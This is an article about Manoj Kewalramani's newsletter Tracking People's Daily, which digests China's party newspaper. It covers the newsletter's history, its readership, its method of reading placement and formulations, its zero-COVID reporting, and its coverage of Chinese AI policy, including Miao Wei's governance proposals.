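# Tracking People's Daily: Manoj Kewalramani's newsletter on Chinese party media

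## The newsletter, its author and its readers

*Tracking People's Daily* is an English-language email newsletter published on Substack. Its author, the Indian China scholar Manoj Kewalramani, reads the weekday editions of the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and sends subscribers a digest with long translated extracts and some commentary. He started summarising the paper in the spring of 2020 and was still doing so in June 2026.

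### The newspaper

The People's Daily dates from 1948 and is controlled by the Central Committee, the body of some two hundred full members that formally leads the party between its five-yearly congresses. The newspaper ranks first among the party media, the outlets that the party or the Chinese state owns and that carry official positions. Its main readers are cadres, the officials and functionaries of party and state. In Andrew Peaple's *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily* (2022), an interview for the online magazine The Wire China, Kewalramani attributed this to the party's size. The party has between 95 and 100 million members, and leaders who want them to behave in a certain way have to tell them so repeatedly. He compared this to a corporate office, where management repeats its goals and codes of conduct until everyone knows them.

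He was less sure that many ordinary Chinese people read the paper daily, since young people in particular are online. But he said they still encounter its positions because other outlets, including the state news agency Xinhua, quickly pick them up.

The People's Daily is repetitive and hard to read. Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, describes how the paper covered Xi Jinping, China's leader, meeting six heads of state at a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security bloc. Each meeting got its own front-page article. Lingua Sinica treats such repetition as a way of showing power and setting the political line for everyone below. Kewalramani told Peaple that one can get through 5,000 characters and still not know exactly what they meant. Few people outside China would read the paper every morning without being paid, which leaves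 room for someone willing to do so.

### From journalism to a daily digest

Kewalramani worked full time as a journalist in India and China before turning to research. He had earlier wanted to be a Bollywood star, according to *Manoj Kewalramani reads the People's Daily every day* (2024), a profile by Table.Media, a German publisher of professional briefings. He now works at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, an independent, non-profit centre for public policy research and teaching. Its *Executive Programme Proposal*, a brochure for a course that began in June 2026, lists him as Fellow, China Studies, and chair of its Indo-Pacific programme. In 2022 Peaple also listed him as a senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, but Takshashila's more recent descriptions of him don't mention that post. He researches Chinese politics, foreign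 policy and China's approaches to new technologies.

The newsletter began as a by-product of a book. Kewalramani used to scan the People's Daily occasionally. In March or April 2020, around the time Wuhan's lockdown was being lifted, he returned to it to learn what the party was telling its own members about the pandemic, and how that related to what it was telling the world. He posted his summaries on a blog and kept writing them after the book, *Smokeless War: China's Quest for Geopolitical Dominance*, a study of the party's communication during the pandemic. He told Peaple that he had expected the paper to be hard going but had come to enjoy it, "as perverse as that might sound", once he had learned how it orders its material.

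He gave a second reason to The China Project, an American news site on China that has since closed. In the extract in Takshashila Institution's *Manoj Kewalramani's interview with The China Project on reading the People's Daily*, he first jokes that the habit is masochism. He then says that when he moved from journalism to research, he found a lot of oversimplification about Chinese policy. China was also closing itself off, which made it easier for outsiders to stop thinking hard about how its leaders and people see the world. He read what the leadership publishes to counter this. Table.Media reported in November 2024 that the reading takes him two to three hours a day on top of his job.

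It is a little unclear when the blog became the present newsletter. Peaple dates the daily summaries to 2020, while Table.Media wrote in late 2024 that the newsletter had been running for three years. Both can be right if the Substack came after the blog. Reletter's *Tracking People's Daily*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory, listed 870 issues in early 2025. Counting back 870 weekdays from January 2025 gives September 2021, which fits Table.Media's date well, though the count is approximate because Kewalramani skips some days and adds essays on others.

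### What subscribers get

Tracking People's Daily's *Xi Meets Min Aung Hlaing* (2026), the edition for 17 June, is fairly typical. It starts on page 1 with Xi's meeting with the president of Myanmar and quotes at length from the readout, the official published summary of the talks. It then gives shorter accounts of Min Aung Hlaing's meetings with two other Chinese leaders, several paragraphs from a front-page commentary on Xi's doctrine of party building, and the agenda of the next legislative session. From page 2 it covers the statistics bureau's figures for January to May, and from page 3 a telephone call between the foreign ministers of China and Pakistan about an agreement between the United States and Iran. For much of the edition, Kewalramani prints the Chinese text directly after the English so subscribers who read Chinese can check the translation.

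Kewalramani's own commentary makes up a small share of the newsletter. In the June edition it is clearest above the economic data, where he identifies foreign trade as the only real bright spot and notes that retail sales had just fallen for the first time since December 2022. A busy reader could read those few lines and skip the thirteen points of figures below them.

Some editions skip the usual page-by-page summary. On 20 October 2025, the day a plenum (a full meeting of the Central Committee) opened in Beijing, Kewalramani devoted the whole issue to one long front-page Xinhua article previewing the meeting.

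Kewalramani has added other material alongside the digest. In late September 2025, the homepage of *Tracking People's Daily* showed an essay on whether the world order is becoming multipolar, a section called Books & Ideas, and episodes of The Great Power Show, a podcast on which he interviews specialists for about an hour. One recent guest had discussed the Trump administration's competition with China, and another had discussed its trade policy.

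The daily digest, the part most people would come for, has been free throughout. Paying subscribers also get a weekly analysis and a monthly brief on India-China relations, according to the newsletter's own description, reproduced in Sidestack's *Tracking People's Daily*, another directory entry. The entry gives no price or date. Reletter listed the newsletter in early 2025 as having "only free issues", so the paid extras may have been added later or suspended at the time, or Reletter may have missed them.

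The newsletter is not quite daily. The September 2025 homepage listed seven editions for the ten weekdays from the 15th to the 26th. The following month, in *Fourth Plenum Preview in the People's Daily*, Kewalramani told readers that a couple of weeks of travel had made him "inconsistent" and that things should now get back on track. They seem to have done so. Full page-by-page editions appeared in February and April 2026, and in the one for 17 June he mentions having covered a related item the day before, so the newsletter was still coming out on consecutive days in mid-2026. Readers who want coverage of every edition of the People's Daily will still find gaps when Kewalramani travels, because he has no staff to fill in.

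### Who reads it

Only Substack and Kewalramani know how many subscribers the newsletter has. No audited figure is public, and Reletter, which sells subscriber numbers, shows its figure for this newsletter only to paid accounts. The posts of September 2025 all had single-digit counts of likes and comments, but these are little evidence of readership because subscribers can read the email without liking or commenting.

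There is better evidence about what sort of people read it. Peaple's introduction to the 2022 interview calls the daily summary "a must-read for China-watchers". Peaple had been a reporter and editor at The Wall Street Journal, with years in Beijing and Hong Kong, and would have known what others in the field were reading, though interviewers do tend to speak well of their guests. The China Project also interviewed Kewalramani about the newsletter, and Table.Media credited it with valuable insights into the logic of the Chinese propaganda apparatus. Two American publications about China and one German publisher, all writing for specialists, have thus covered a free newsletter from Bengaluru.

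A recommendation from someone in the field may count for more. Changhao Wei writes the newsletter of NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, and recommends five other newsletters there, including *Tracking People's Daily* and Sinocism, Bill Bishop's widely read newsletter on China. Wei translates Chinese official documents, so he doesn't need Kewalramani's help with the language, but the digest presumably saves readers like him time.

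Press quotes and book endorsements are weak evidence of the newsletter's readership. The Takshashila Institution records that CNN quoted Kewalramani in February 2025 and The Washington Post in June, but reporters call think-tank scholars for many reasons, and neither item shows that the reporter had read the newsletter. A former Indian national security adviser and a former foreign secretary endorsed his latest book, which shows his standing in Delhi but not that either of them reads the newsletter. *Li Qiang* (Kewalramani, 2025), an edition from early November, opens by inviting subscribers in Singapore to meet him for coffee the following week, a modest hint that he has readers abroad.

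This evidence suggests a small professional readership of researchers, journalists and people in policy in several countries. It is not a record of citations in scholarship or government papers, and the description "must-read" is not a measurement.

### The view from India

Most of the well-known English-language writing on Chinese politics comes from the United States and Europe. Kewalramani writes from India, which has a long disputed border with China, where the two countries had a deadly clash in 2020. Xi and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, met in 2024 and 2025 and began to repair relations.

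The difference shows in what he selects. In July 2024 the People's Daily carried China's foreign trade figures for the first half of the year. The headline in Tracking People's Daily, "China-India & China-Russia Trade Grows", singled out two of China's trading partners. It also mentioned Xi's diplomacy with Bangladesh, India's neighbour. An American editor would more likely have picked out the United States. Headlines are limited evidence, though. *India-China Ties* (Kewalramani 2025), the edition of 2 April, led with the relationship between the two countries, but it came the day after the 75th anniversary of their diplomatic relations, when the People's Daily had its own reasons to give India space. On an ordinary day India may not come up at all.

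Being Indian also gives Kewalramani access to meetings such as a Track II dialogue in Chengdu, where scholars and former officials talked without formally representing their governments. An Indian defence think tank and Sichuan University hosted it. The trip was part of the travel that interrupted the newsletter in October 2025. Kewalramani called the visit "brief but rather productive" and promised subscribers an account of it.

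Kewalramani openly argues for a particular Indian approach to China. In February 2026 he used the newsletter to announce *Taming the Dragon*, a book on how India should deal with China, which the Delhi publisher Rupa brought out that March. He calls it his book, but the endorsements make clear that he edited it and that colleagues at Takshashila wrote parts of it. In *Book Announcement*, Kewalramani (2026) says the book's central argument is that Indian policy should rest on *atma-shakti*, or self-strengthening, in everything from military preparedness to trade and technology. One of the aims he sets for India is to "emerge as a major power in the Chinese mind". The party's own newspaper is an obvious place for someone with that aim to look for signs of how much India matters to China, and a monthly brief on India-China relations is a natural product for him to sell.

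Several other services bring Chinese official texts to English readers, but most cover a wider range of sources or serve a more specialized audience. NPC Observer translates legislative and government documents. The financial news service MNI condenses the morning's Chinese press into a few market-focused bullet points, as in *MNI China Press Digest Feb 12* (Porylo, 2026). Takshashila has a second newsletter, *Eye on China*, where *It's The Rules, Stupid*, by Kewalramani's colleague Anushka Saxena, analyzes an article from the Chinese military's newspaper and introduces a regular section on what Chinese-language media publish about India. Kewalramani covers one newspaper, in the order in which the party's editors laid it out.

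## How the newsletter reads an official newspaper

Kewalramani reads the People's Daily in page order because its editors fill the pages to a pattern. Someone who knows the pattern will notice when a story turns up in an unusual place. Kewalramani described the pattern to Jonathan Landreth in *How to read the People's Daily*, the edited transcript of his interview with The China Project. The front page is for the top leaders, above all Xi, and he compares it to a corporate bulletin about what the chief executive has been doing. Page 2 usually covers the economy, page 3 foreign affairs and page 4 other domestic stories. A theory page further in can be very dry but sometimes explains how the party interprets one of its own slogans. He says the world news page near the end is the only place where he finds bad news, such as inflation in Britain, a train accident or something miserable in the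 United States.

### One edition taken apart

The edition for Thursday 16 May 2024, *Xi's Vision for Comprehensively Deepening Reforms & Opening Up* (Kewalramani, 2024), follows this order only loosely. On page 1, Kewalramani starts with a letter from Xi to villagers who live below the Great Wall at Badaling, then mentions the Russian edition of a book of Xi's remarks. His third item is a report on Xi's new article in Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, which collects Xi's statements on economic reform from 2012 to 2024. But he puts the reform article first in the email's subject line because, he says, the collection is useful reading before the plenum due that July.

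He then quotes three long passages from Qiushi itself, each in English followed by the Chinese. One, from January 2024, concerns "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology. In the Chinese, Xi says that these forces need both government planning and market mechanisms. The English omits that sentence without an ellipsis, so a subscriber who reads only English would miss a statement that bears on how much room Xi means to leave to markets. Where Xinhua has published an English report, Kewalramani quotes that and usually leaves out the Chinese.

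Kewalramani treats a visit by Pakistan's foreign minister differently. The People's Daily had split the story between pages 1 and 3, and he combines the two parts. He adds the Chinese foreign ministry's longer readout, in which Pakistani officials brief their hosts on the investigation into a March attack on a convoy of Chinese workers. He also draws on three other news outlets. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn supplies the minister's remarks on Kashmir. The German broadcaster DW reports that Gwadar, a port built by China in Pakistan, received 22 ships in its best year. The Hindu, an Indian daily, cites World Bank data showing that Pakistan's debt to China rose from $7.6 billion in 2016 to $26.5 billion in 2022. Chinese leaders had called the two countries "iron-clad brothers". Kewalramani has plainly set up a contrast with that description, but he draws no conclusion from it.

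Kewalramani returns to the front page for what he calls a "long, long" article on living standards, signed with the pen name Ren Ping. He then goes to page 3, to page 18 for a trade commentary by Zhong Sheng (a collective pen name for commentary on foreign affairs), and back to page 3 for a vice premier's trip to Uzbekistan. He writes only a few sentences of his own analysis in the whole edition, and interprets the paper almost entirely through which items he selects and which he places side by side.

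### What the editors left out

The post for 2 April 2021, Tracking People's Daily (2021), is much shorter. It has no Chinese text, and Kewalramani mostly summarises in his own words. He admits that reform of state-owned enterprises isn't his field and asks readers to send him anything good on it. He refuses to name the foreigners whom the People's Daily had quoted in support of legislative changes in Hong Kong, because he hadn't verified who they were. That week, Le Monde had reported that a French contributor to CGTN, China's English-language state broadcaster, did not exist. The Chinese foreign ministry denied the report.

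The post's most useful observation is about how the People's Daily covered a proposed international treaty on pandemics. Many leaders from Europe, Africa and East Asia had signed an article calling for the treaty, but the paper's world news page presented the proposal as a call by the World Health Organization for joint action and left out the leaders. Kewalramani calls this a "really interesting omission" and offers no explanation. He told Landreth that he mentions what the paper leaves out in order to ask why, and that the reason may be political or just a lack of space.

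Kewalramani was surer about an omission in November 2022. In *China-Indonesia Ties* (2022), he compared the declaration of the G20 summit in Bali with the extracts in People's Daily. The newspaper printed the full paragraph on the war in Ukraine but left out the last sentence of the next paragraph, "Today's era must not be of war." The sentence echoed what Narendra Modi had told Vladimir Putin that September, and Indians had seen its inclusion in the declaration as a diplomatic success. He writes that, after more than a decade in the news media, he usually attributes such gaps to incompetence rather than malice, but he decided that this one was deliberate and "rather petty".

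Kewalramani's reading is plausible because the obvious alternative, that the editors wanted to spare Russia, fits poorly with the paragraph they did print. That paragraph records a United Nations resolution deploring Russian aggression "in the strongest terms". Still, he is inferring a motive from one missing sentence.

### Why a change of wording might mean something

The newsletter reads the People's Daily this way because the party relies on the paper, above any other outlet, to instruct its huge membership. Senior people therefore control what goes into it, how it is worded and where it appears. Changes in wording are also their choice, so an outsider can learn something from them about what the leadership wants.

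Kewalramani has some first-hand evidence of this control. He worked as an editor at CGTN from 2013, including during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. He told Landreth that the broadcaster ignored the protests for a long time while its editors worked out what was politically acceptable. The staff used Xinhua as their benchmark and waited for it to act first. When CGTN did cover the protests, it reported on how they inconvenienced people.

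The last step is the weak one, because tight control makes it likely that someone intended a change but doesn't reveal what they intended. Kewalramani gave an example in *How to Grok the CCP*, an interview with Jordan Schneider for the American newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2021, amid talk of giving China a more "lovable" image, the People's Daily ran a long commentary on how Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier, had widened China's circle of friends in the 1950s. Kewalramani first wondered whether somebody was telling Xi to drop the country's abrasive style of diplomacy. The text also supported reading the commentary as a call to pay more attention to developing countries, and he later thought this more likely because propaganda and policy had since moved in that direction.

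The simplest signal to read is a story's position. Stories about Xi normally run at the top of the front page, and Kewalramani told Peaple that it's surprising when Xi isn't there. An inspection tour by Xi can take up nearly the whole page, while the other top leaders get brief notices according to protocol.

Pen names show whose view a commentary expresses. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, explains two of them in its monthly report *China's Political Discourse December 2022*. "Zhong Yin" sounds like the Chinese for "important voice" and signals the prevailing view among the leaders. "Ren Zhongping" stands for "important People's Daily commentaries", which a team at the newspaper writes to reflect views at the top of the party. An article under either name deserves more weight than one by an ordinary contributor.

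Kewalramani also tracks formulations, the fixed official phrases of party language. He looks at when a phrase first appears in the paper, how often it recurs, how writers define it and which contexts it disappears from. The China Media Project counts phrases more formally, ranking them on a six-tier scale by the number of People's Daily articles that contain them.

Counting phrases can also mislead. In December 2022, when the government dismantled its COVID controls, the phrase "epidemic prevention and control" rose to the top tier by frequency. A reader who saw only the totals might have concluded that the controls were getting stricter.

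Literal translation can also mislead. In a speech for the party's centenary in 2021, Xi used a phrase that was translated into English as "broken heads" and "bleeding skulls". Media around the world took it as talk of conflict. Kewalramani told Landreth that it was a colloquial expression meant to stir a domestic audience, not a sign that war was near.

### Common prosperity and video games

Kewalramani's best example of what the method can detect, from his 2022 interview with Peaple, is "common prosperity", Xi's slogan for reducing inequality. It became prominent in August 2021, and articles soon explained what it did not mean. By December, writers in the paper insisted that it was not a programme of hard redistribution and harshly criticised welfare states, which they said would encourage laziness. After that the phrase faded. Li Keqiang, then premier, used it once, obliquely, in the government's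 2022 annual work report. On the day of the interview that May, the head of the trade union federation used it twice in a People's Daily article without giving details. Kewalramani concluded that the leadership had made it a lower priority.

He reached this conclusion by tracking how "common prosperity" was defined and in what context it appeared, as well as how often, which is more careful than only counting words. But the premier's report is also an official text, so the agreement between the two sources shows only that the leaders were talking less about common prosperity. Checking whether they were also doing less about it would require looking at taxes and spending. Kewalramani also says he recognised the underlying debate only in hindsight.

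His gaming example names the wrong newspaper. He told Peaple that when an opinion piece in the People's Daily calls gaming "the opium of the masses or something like that", government departments may start to act. The well-known article that called online games "spiritual opium" appeared on 3 August 2021 in the Economic Information Daily, a newspaper run by Xinhua. Shares in Tencent, China's largest games company, fell sharply that day. At the end of the month, the regulator limited children to three hours of online games in a normal week.

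The episode still supports the general point, since an attack in the official press did come shortly before a new rule. It is weaker evidence for reading the People's Daily in particular, because someone who read only that paper would have missed the article that moved the market.

### Zero-COVID

The hardest test of this way of reading was China's policy of stamping out every COVID-19 outbreak, known as "dynamic zero" or "dynamic clearing". In May 2022 Kewalramani told Peaple that regular readers of the People's Daily had known very early that the policy would not shift. Western journalists were describing a debate in China about living with the virus, while the paper presented the policy as a political imperative. He was right about the next six months. China Digital Times' *Censors continue clampdown on criticism of zero covid policy* (2022) reports that the paper defended the policy in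 editorials on three consecutive days that October, one of which included the line "We will not waver."

The newsletter for 17 November came out three weeks before dynamic clearing ended. Its subject line repeats the claim of that day's Zhong Yin commentary that the policy was the most economical and effective strategy. Kewalramani translates the commentary at length, including the argument that the policy had the lowest overall cost to society. At the bottom, under "Other Stories", he reports that cases were approaching 20,000 a day and that People's Daily had very little on the difficulties. Residents of Guangzhou had broken through lockdown barriers. Several cities had called off mass testing after the central government issued new rules the week before, and people were confused about what was allowed. Kewalramani took most of this from the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper.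 He did not predict a reversal, but this outside reporting was a better guide to what happened in December than the commentary.

In retrospect, the word "optimizing" in official commentaries was also a hint. CCP Watch's *Weekly Report 4|96 11.12.22-11.18.22* (2022), a digest of party sources, counted four Zhong Yin commentaries that week that praised the government for "optimizing" its measures while still insisting on dynamic zero. At the time, the word came with a firm promise that nothing fundamental would change.

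The official line then changed within days. On 21 November Sun Chunlan, the vice premier in charge of the COVID response, said officials must bring infections down to zero as they emerged. BusinessLIVE's *From quarantine camps to 'omicron is harmless', China spins Covid-19* (2022) reports that nine days later Sun said the virus had weakened. Daily Maverick's *China official behind strict Covid lockdowns softens stance* noted that Sun had also dropped the term "dynamic Covid-Zero". On 2 December the People's Daily quoted health experts in favour of letting patients quarantine at home, which Teng (2022), reporting for the news agency AFP, called a marked departure from the existing rules. The government abandoned the policy on 7 December.

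The disappearance of a formulation did signal the change, and people who watch for such things noticed. Pekingnology, another English-language newsletter on China, published *China signals a new phase of COVID control* a few days before the announcement. But the signal gave only about a week's warning, after months of text that suggested the opposite.

In August 2022, Kewalramani testified before a commission that advises the US Congress on China. His written evidence was published as Kewalramani (2022), *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He later told Landreth that in that testimony he had doubted protests would end the policy and had expected a gradual phase-out. He said the Chinese government had left him "with egg on my face".

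### Hidden debate, vague language and timing

The episode supports an old complaint that party media conceal disagreement until it is over. In November, the People's Daily had shown its readers only resolve on zero-COVID. After the reversal, its website published an article of more than 9,000 words on how the leaders had consulted medical experts since 10 November. Jane Cai noted in the South China Morning Post that the article acknowledged "different views" about the policy.

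Kewalramani accepts the complaint, and told Schneider that people who read only official publications come to believe that everyone in China thinks alike. He thinks there is much more debate than outsiders assume, but that it happens elsewhere, for instance among Chinese academics whom few foreigners read. He sensibly recommends reading more widely, and so concedes that the People's Daily is not enough.

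The language is also vague, and Kewalramani argued to Peaple that much of this vagueness is intentional. If Xi calls for "high-quality development" without defining it, local officials have room to experiment, and nobody can easily blame the top leaders for failures. (Teng reports that on 3 December 2022 the government's COVID task force used an interview with the People's Daily to blame over-zealous local officials.) Kewalramani added that Xi probably doesn't know the details either.

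His remedy is to follow a policy down through the party and state. In the course he sketched for Schneider, students would first learn what each party and state department does and how the official media fit together. They would then read leaders' speeches and Politburo readouts, followed by guidelines from the Central Committee and the cabinet. For homework they would trace how ministries interpreted those guidelines and what happened on the ground. Ministries sometimes read the same guideline very differently, so a reader can't tell from the front page what a slogan will mean in practice.

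Kewalramani also reads bad news indirectly. During the 2022 Shanghai lockdown, the People's Daily ran no stories about residents struggling to get food, but it did report policies to make sure they could get it. He treats such reassurances as tacit admissions that a problem exists. The method is limited because reassurances don't show the scale of the problem. He told Landreth that he wouldn't have known about the terrible floods in China in the summer of 2023 from the paper alone, and that he checks what he reads against data and the work of foreign correspondents.

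Kewalramani thinks People's Daily gives a sense of the leaders' world view, but that the date of any action is "really, really difficult to figure out". When the government cracked down on online education in 2021, investment bank analysts went back to Xi's old speeches and found that he had raised the subject years before. Kewalramani was unimpressed, because Xi "says a lot of things" and nobody can tell in advance which of them will become policy.

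### A statistical test of the front page

Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong tested part of this reasoning with software in *Reading China*, a 2018 working paper. They trained a neural network on five years of People's Daily articles to predict from the text which ones the editors had put on the front page, then tested it on articles from the following quarter. If its accuracy changed sharply, the editors had probably begun to rank subjects differently. Chan and Zhong called the size of this change the Policy Change Index and calculated it for each quarter from 1951 to 2018. Its peaks matched some of the largest changes in Chinese policy, including the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978.

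This is decent support for the claim that placement carries information, since the network had no knowledge of Chinese politics to read into a headline. It is weaker evidence that the index can predict policy changes, because Chan and Zhong already knew the history when they compared it with the peaks, and there have been few changes of that size to compare. The index also doesn't show the direction of a change, so someone still has to read the articles that the network misclassified to find out what changed. Because it measures change by the quarter, it would have been little help with a reversal like that of December 2022, when the official wording and the policy changed within the same fortnight.

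## What it reports on artificial intelligence and technological self-reliance

Chinese official writing on artificial intelligence relies on four formulations, which Kewalramani mostly translates without explaining. "Self-reliance", short for "self-reliance and self-strengthening in science and technology", is the aim of not depending on foreign technology. "New quality productive forces", Xi's term from 2023, is a theory of growth through advanced technology. Marxists use "productive forces" for a society's labour, tools and know-how.

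Under the "new whole-nation system", the state directs companies, universities and laboratories to work on the same technical problem. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) gives the official English as "new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide". "AI+" is a government programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and government, with targets and dates.

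The four terms are easy to confuse because officials often use several in one sentence, but they mean different things. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model running on imported chips advances AI+ but not self-reliance. A factory that modernises its production line can count towards new quality productive forces without using any AI.

### The plenum preview

Self-reliance is the oldest of these ideas in Xinhua's preview of the Fourth Plenum, which Kewalramani translated on 20 October 2025. The plenum was due to review proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). The preview goes back to January 2021, when Xi told provincial and ministerial leaders that a high level of self-reliance was the essential feature of China's new pattern of development. In the English version in Tracking People's Daily, they had to understand the matter "from the height of survival and development". The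 Chinese phrase printed below it, 能不能生存和发展, is blunter and means "whether or not one can survive and develop".

Xinhua then lists what five years of effort have produced. China now has "independently developed high-performance chips and operating systems", large AI models that serve thousands of industries, and robots that raise productivity. It makes more than 10 million new energy vehicles a year, and Xinhua claims that the country leads the world in drones, high-speed rail and quantum technology. Xinhua lists AI alongside the self-reliance projects, but praises it mainly for being useful to industry rather than for being developed in China.

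In July 2025, Xi visited a valve factory in Yangquan, in the northern province of Shanxi, and said that China must not lose its traditional industries but should upgrade them through innovation. The article uses the visit to explain why the next plan should give new quality productive forces "a more prominent strategic position". Officials evidently mean the term to cover old industries as well as laboratories.

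In his one sentence of interpretation, Kewalramani tells subscribers that the piece offers "some useful signals of continuity in economic policy". He doesn't tie this to any passage, and he doesn't comment on the self-reliance quotation or the technology list. The passage he marks as important concerns American pressure. His reading fits self-reliance well, since Xinhua framed the coming plan with a remark nearly five years old. It fits new quality productive forces less well, since the term didn't exist in 2021 and was now moving up the list of priorities. The article was also likely to stress continuity because it was written to celebrate the leadership's last five years.

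### The Politburo studies AI

Xi had applied the same aim to AI six months earlier. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the body of about two dozen leaders at the top of the party, held a study session on it, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wanted better domestic chips and software, more use of AI in scientific research, new laws, and monitoring of the technology's risks. The People's Daily then published a selection of Xi's remarks. In one, according to Chinascope's *People's Daily Quotes Xi Jinping on Artificial Intelligence Direction for China*, he admitted that China must face the gaps and redouble its efforts.

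Searches of the newsletter found no edition on the session, so this section does not include Kewalramani's reading of it. He was publishing that month and may well have covered it.

Other specialists read it closely, with different questions in mind. Bill Bishop, in Sinocism, called the meeting "more bad news for Nvidia in China", referring to the American company that dominates the AI chip market. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* highlights Xi's demand for a "self-controlled" system of AI hardware and software. It interprets this as a call for independence from foreign suppliers, much as Bishop does, and also records how quickly provincial leaders publicly declared their agreement.

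A contributor to ChinaTalk asked why the Politburo had chosen AI at that moment. Its only earlier AI session, in 2018, followed a national AI plan issued in 2017 and was presumably meant to explain that plan to officials. For 2025, the contributor's "obvious answer" was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had drawn the attention of the top leaders that winter, though new funding programmes might also have played a part. The dates fit, but an outsider can check little else. The consultancy Trivium China noted in *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) that no other science and technology topic had ever had two sessions, which is better evidence of AI's priority than the adjectives in the readout.

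### AI+ at home and abroad

Xi had also told the Politburo to put practical application first, and AI+ is the programme for doing so. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the detailed guideline for AI+, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), on 26 August. The People's Daily reported it on page 4 the next day, and Tracking People's Daily (2025) translated the outline.

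The guideline covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihood, governance and global cooperation. It also sets out eight kinds of support for them, including stronger foundation models, data, computing power, open-source software and trained people. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China should have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

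Kewalramani does not comment on any of this. A sentence on the targets would have helped, because it is unclear from the translated outline whether 70% is a share of people, firms or devices.

He also skipped a longer article on page 7 of the same edition by Zhang and Huo (2025), a Tsinghua University professor and the head of an innovation centre at the state planning agency. The article, which Sinocism translated, began with Xi's words from the April session about the whole-nation system and self-reliance. It was probably more useful than the outline on page 4 for a subscriber who wanted to know how a planner connects AI+ with self-reliance.

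With Beijing about to mark 80 years since the end of the Second World War, Kewalramani gave much more room that day to two articles on the history of the war, and explained why the party's version of it mattered for present policy. Terms from technology policy still appear elsewhere in his digest. Premier Li Qiang calls for "AI + service trade" in a page 1 report on exports, and on page 2 General Zhang Youxia tells the armed forces to draw strength from self-reliance in science and technology.

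Within a month, China followed up on the guideline's sixth area, global cooperation, with a diplomatic proposal. The *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), proposed on 23 September 2025 and published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, invites all countries to run their own AI+ campaigns, suited to their national conditions. It also recommends that other governments "develop new quality productive forces at a faster pace", a phrase from Chinese domestic politics that is probably unclear to officials who don't follow it.

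Kewalramani (2025) listed "New AI+ Cooperation Initiative" third in his headline for 25 September, after Xi's policy in Xinjiang and a Chinese development scheme. The body of that post was not found, so his assessment of the initiative is unknown.

### A former minister's case for AI in the factory

Kewalramani's fullest treatment of AI is *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), published on 11 March during the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body. In it, he translates an article from that day's People's Daily theory page by Miao Wei, a former minister of industry and information technology who now sits on the advisory body's standing committee. Kewalramani calls the article "an extremely important read" that sets out a significant view among China's elite. The 15th Five-Year Plan was on the legislature's agenda at the time, but the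 post does not discuss the plan's text.

Miao first lists China's strengths. Its companies release their models openly, which lets small firms build on them. China's AI computing capacity passed 1,590 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The country had released 1,509 large models by June 2025, about 40% of the world's total. Renewable power is plentiful, and more than five million people a year graduate in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

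Miao is also fairly candid about weaknesses. Chinese chips are individually less powerful, so engineers link more than ten thousand of them into a cluster to compensate. Nvidia and other American firms still "firmly control" the advanced chips and development tools that the industry depends on. China has more than 43,000 smart factories, but Miao admits that most of them rely on automated equipment and ordinary industrial software, and make only shallow use of AI.

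The spending gap is even larger. According to Miao, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan about $650 billion in capital spending for 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Leading Chinese AI companies generally spent around 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2025. The state's AI investment fund holds 60 billion yuan.

Miao proposes making manufacturing the "main battlefield". He wants companies, universities and suppliers to treat AI as a "team competition", forming consortia to share risks and work together on high-end chips and basic software. This is close to the new whole-nation system, although he doesn't use the term and insists that companies should lead. He would also convert China's robots and machine tools to intelligent control, since the country already has so many. He wants easier stock-market listings, loans secured on patents and insurance against failed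 research.

Kewalramani sums this up accurately. He reads Miao as wanting the government to ensure that AI investment, research and applications all strengthen Chinese industry. Kewalramani recommends Miao's ideas on finance and on regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test products on a limited scale with some rules relaxed.

Kewalramani disagrees with Miao about jobs. Miao argues that AI will affect work as earlier technologies did, replacing dirty and dangerous jobs first and creating new occupations, as cars turned carriage drivers into chauffeurs. Kewalramani finds this "far more sanguine" than he would be, because AI threatens other kinds of jobs too. His objection is a good one, because Miao himself says that AI takes over repetitive and procedural tasks, which describes much office work, and Miao's evidence that the loss will be manageable is that mass displacement hasn't happened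 yet. Kewalramani does credit Miao for calling for retraining and a stronger social safety net.

The post is also the nearest substitute for Kewalramani's missing commentary on the April 2025 session, since Miao builds his article around Xi's remarks there. Miao opens his section on industry with the line about facing the gaps. He also repeats, almost word for word, the phrase about a "self-controlled" system of hardware and software that Lingua Sinica singled out, and treats that system as something still to be built. Bishop saw a message about Nvidia, but Kewalramani's introduction emphasises factories and counts computing hardware among China's strengths. It doesn't mention the dependence on American chips, which subscribers will find only in the translation, so it gives a rosier picture of Chinese hardware than Miao does.

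### Risk, and a word with two meanings

Miao's section on governance repeats, without quotation marks, Xi's call for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He says these might require companies, especially the largest, to plan for emergencies and accept defined duties for the safety of their products. Several government departments would share responsibility for responding. Regular drills for self-driving cars, health care and finance would simulate deepfakes, the poisoning of a model's training data and inputs designed to fool it.

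He thinks the risks are changing. He now adds "value infiltration" and "cognitive manipulation", which concern what people believe, to the visible risks of data leaks and biased algorithms. In a party newspaper, "value infiltration" usually refers to unwelcome political ideas, often foreign ones. An English-speaking reader expecting a chapter on AI safety would find model failures and ideological threats on the same list.

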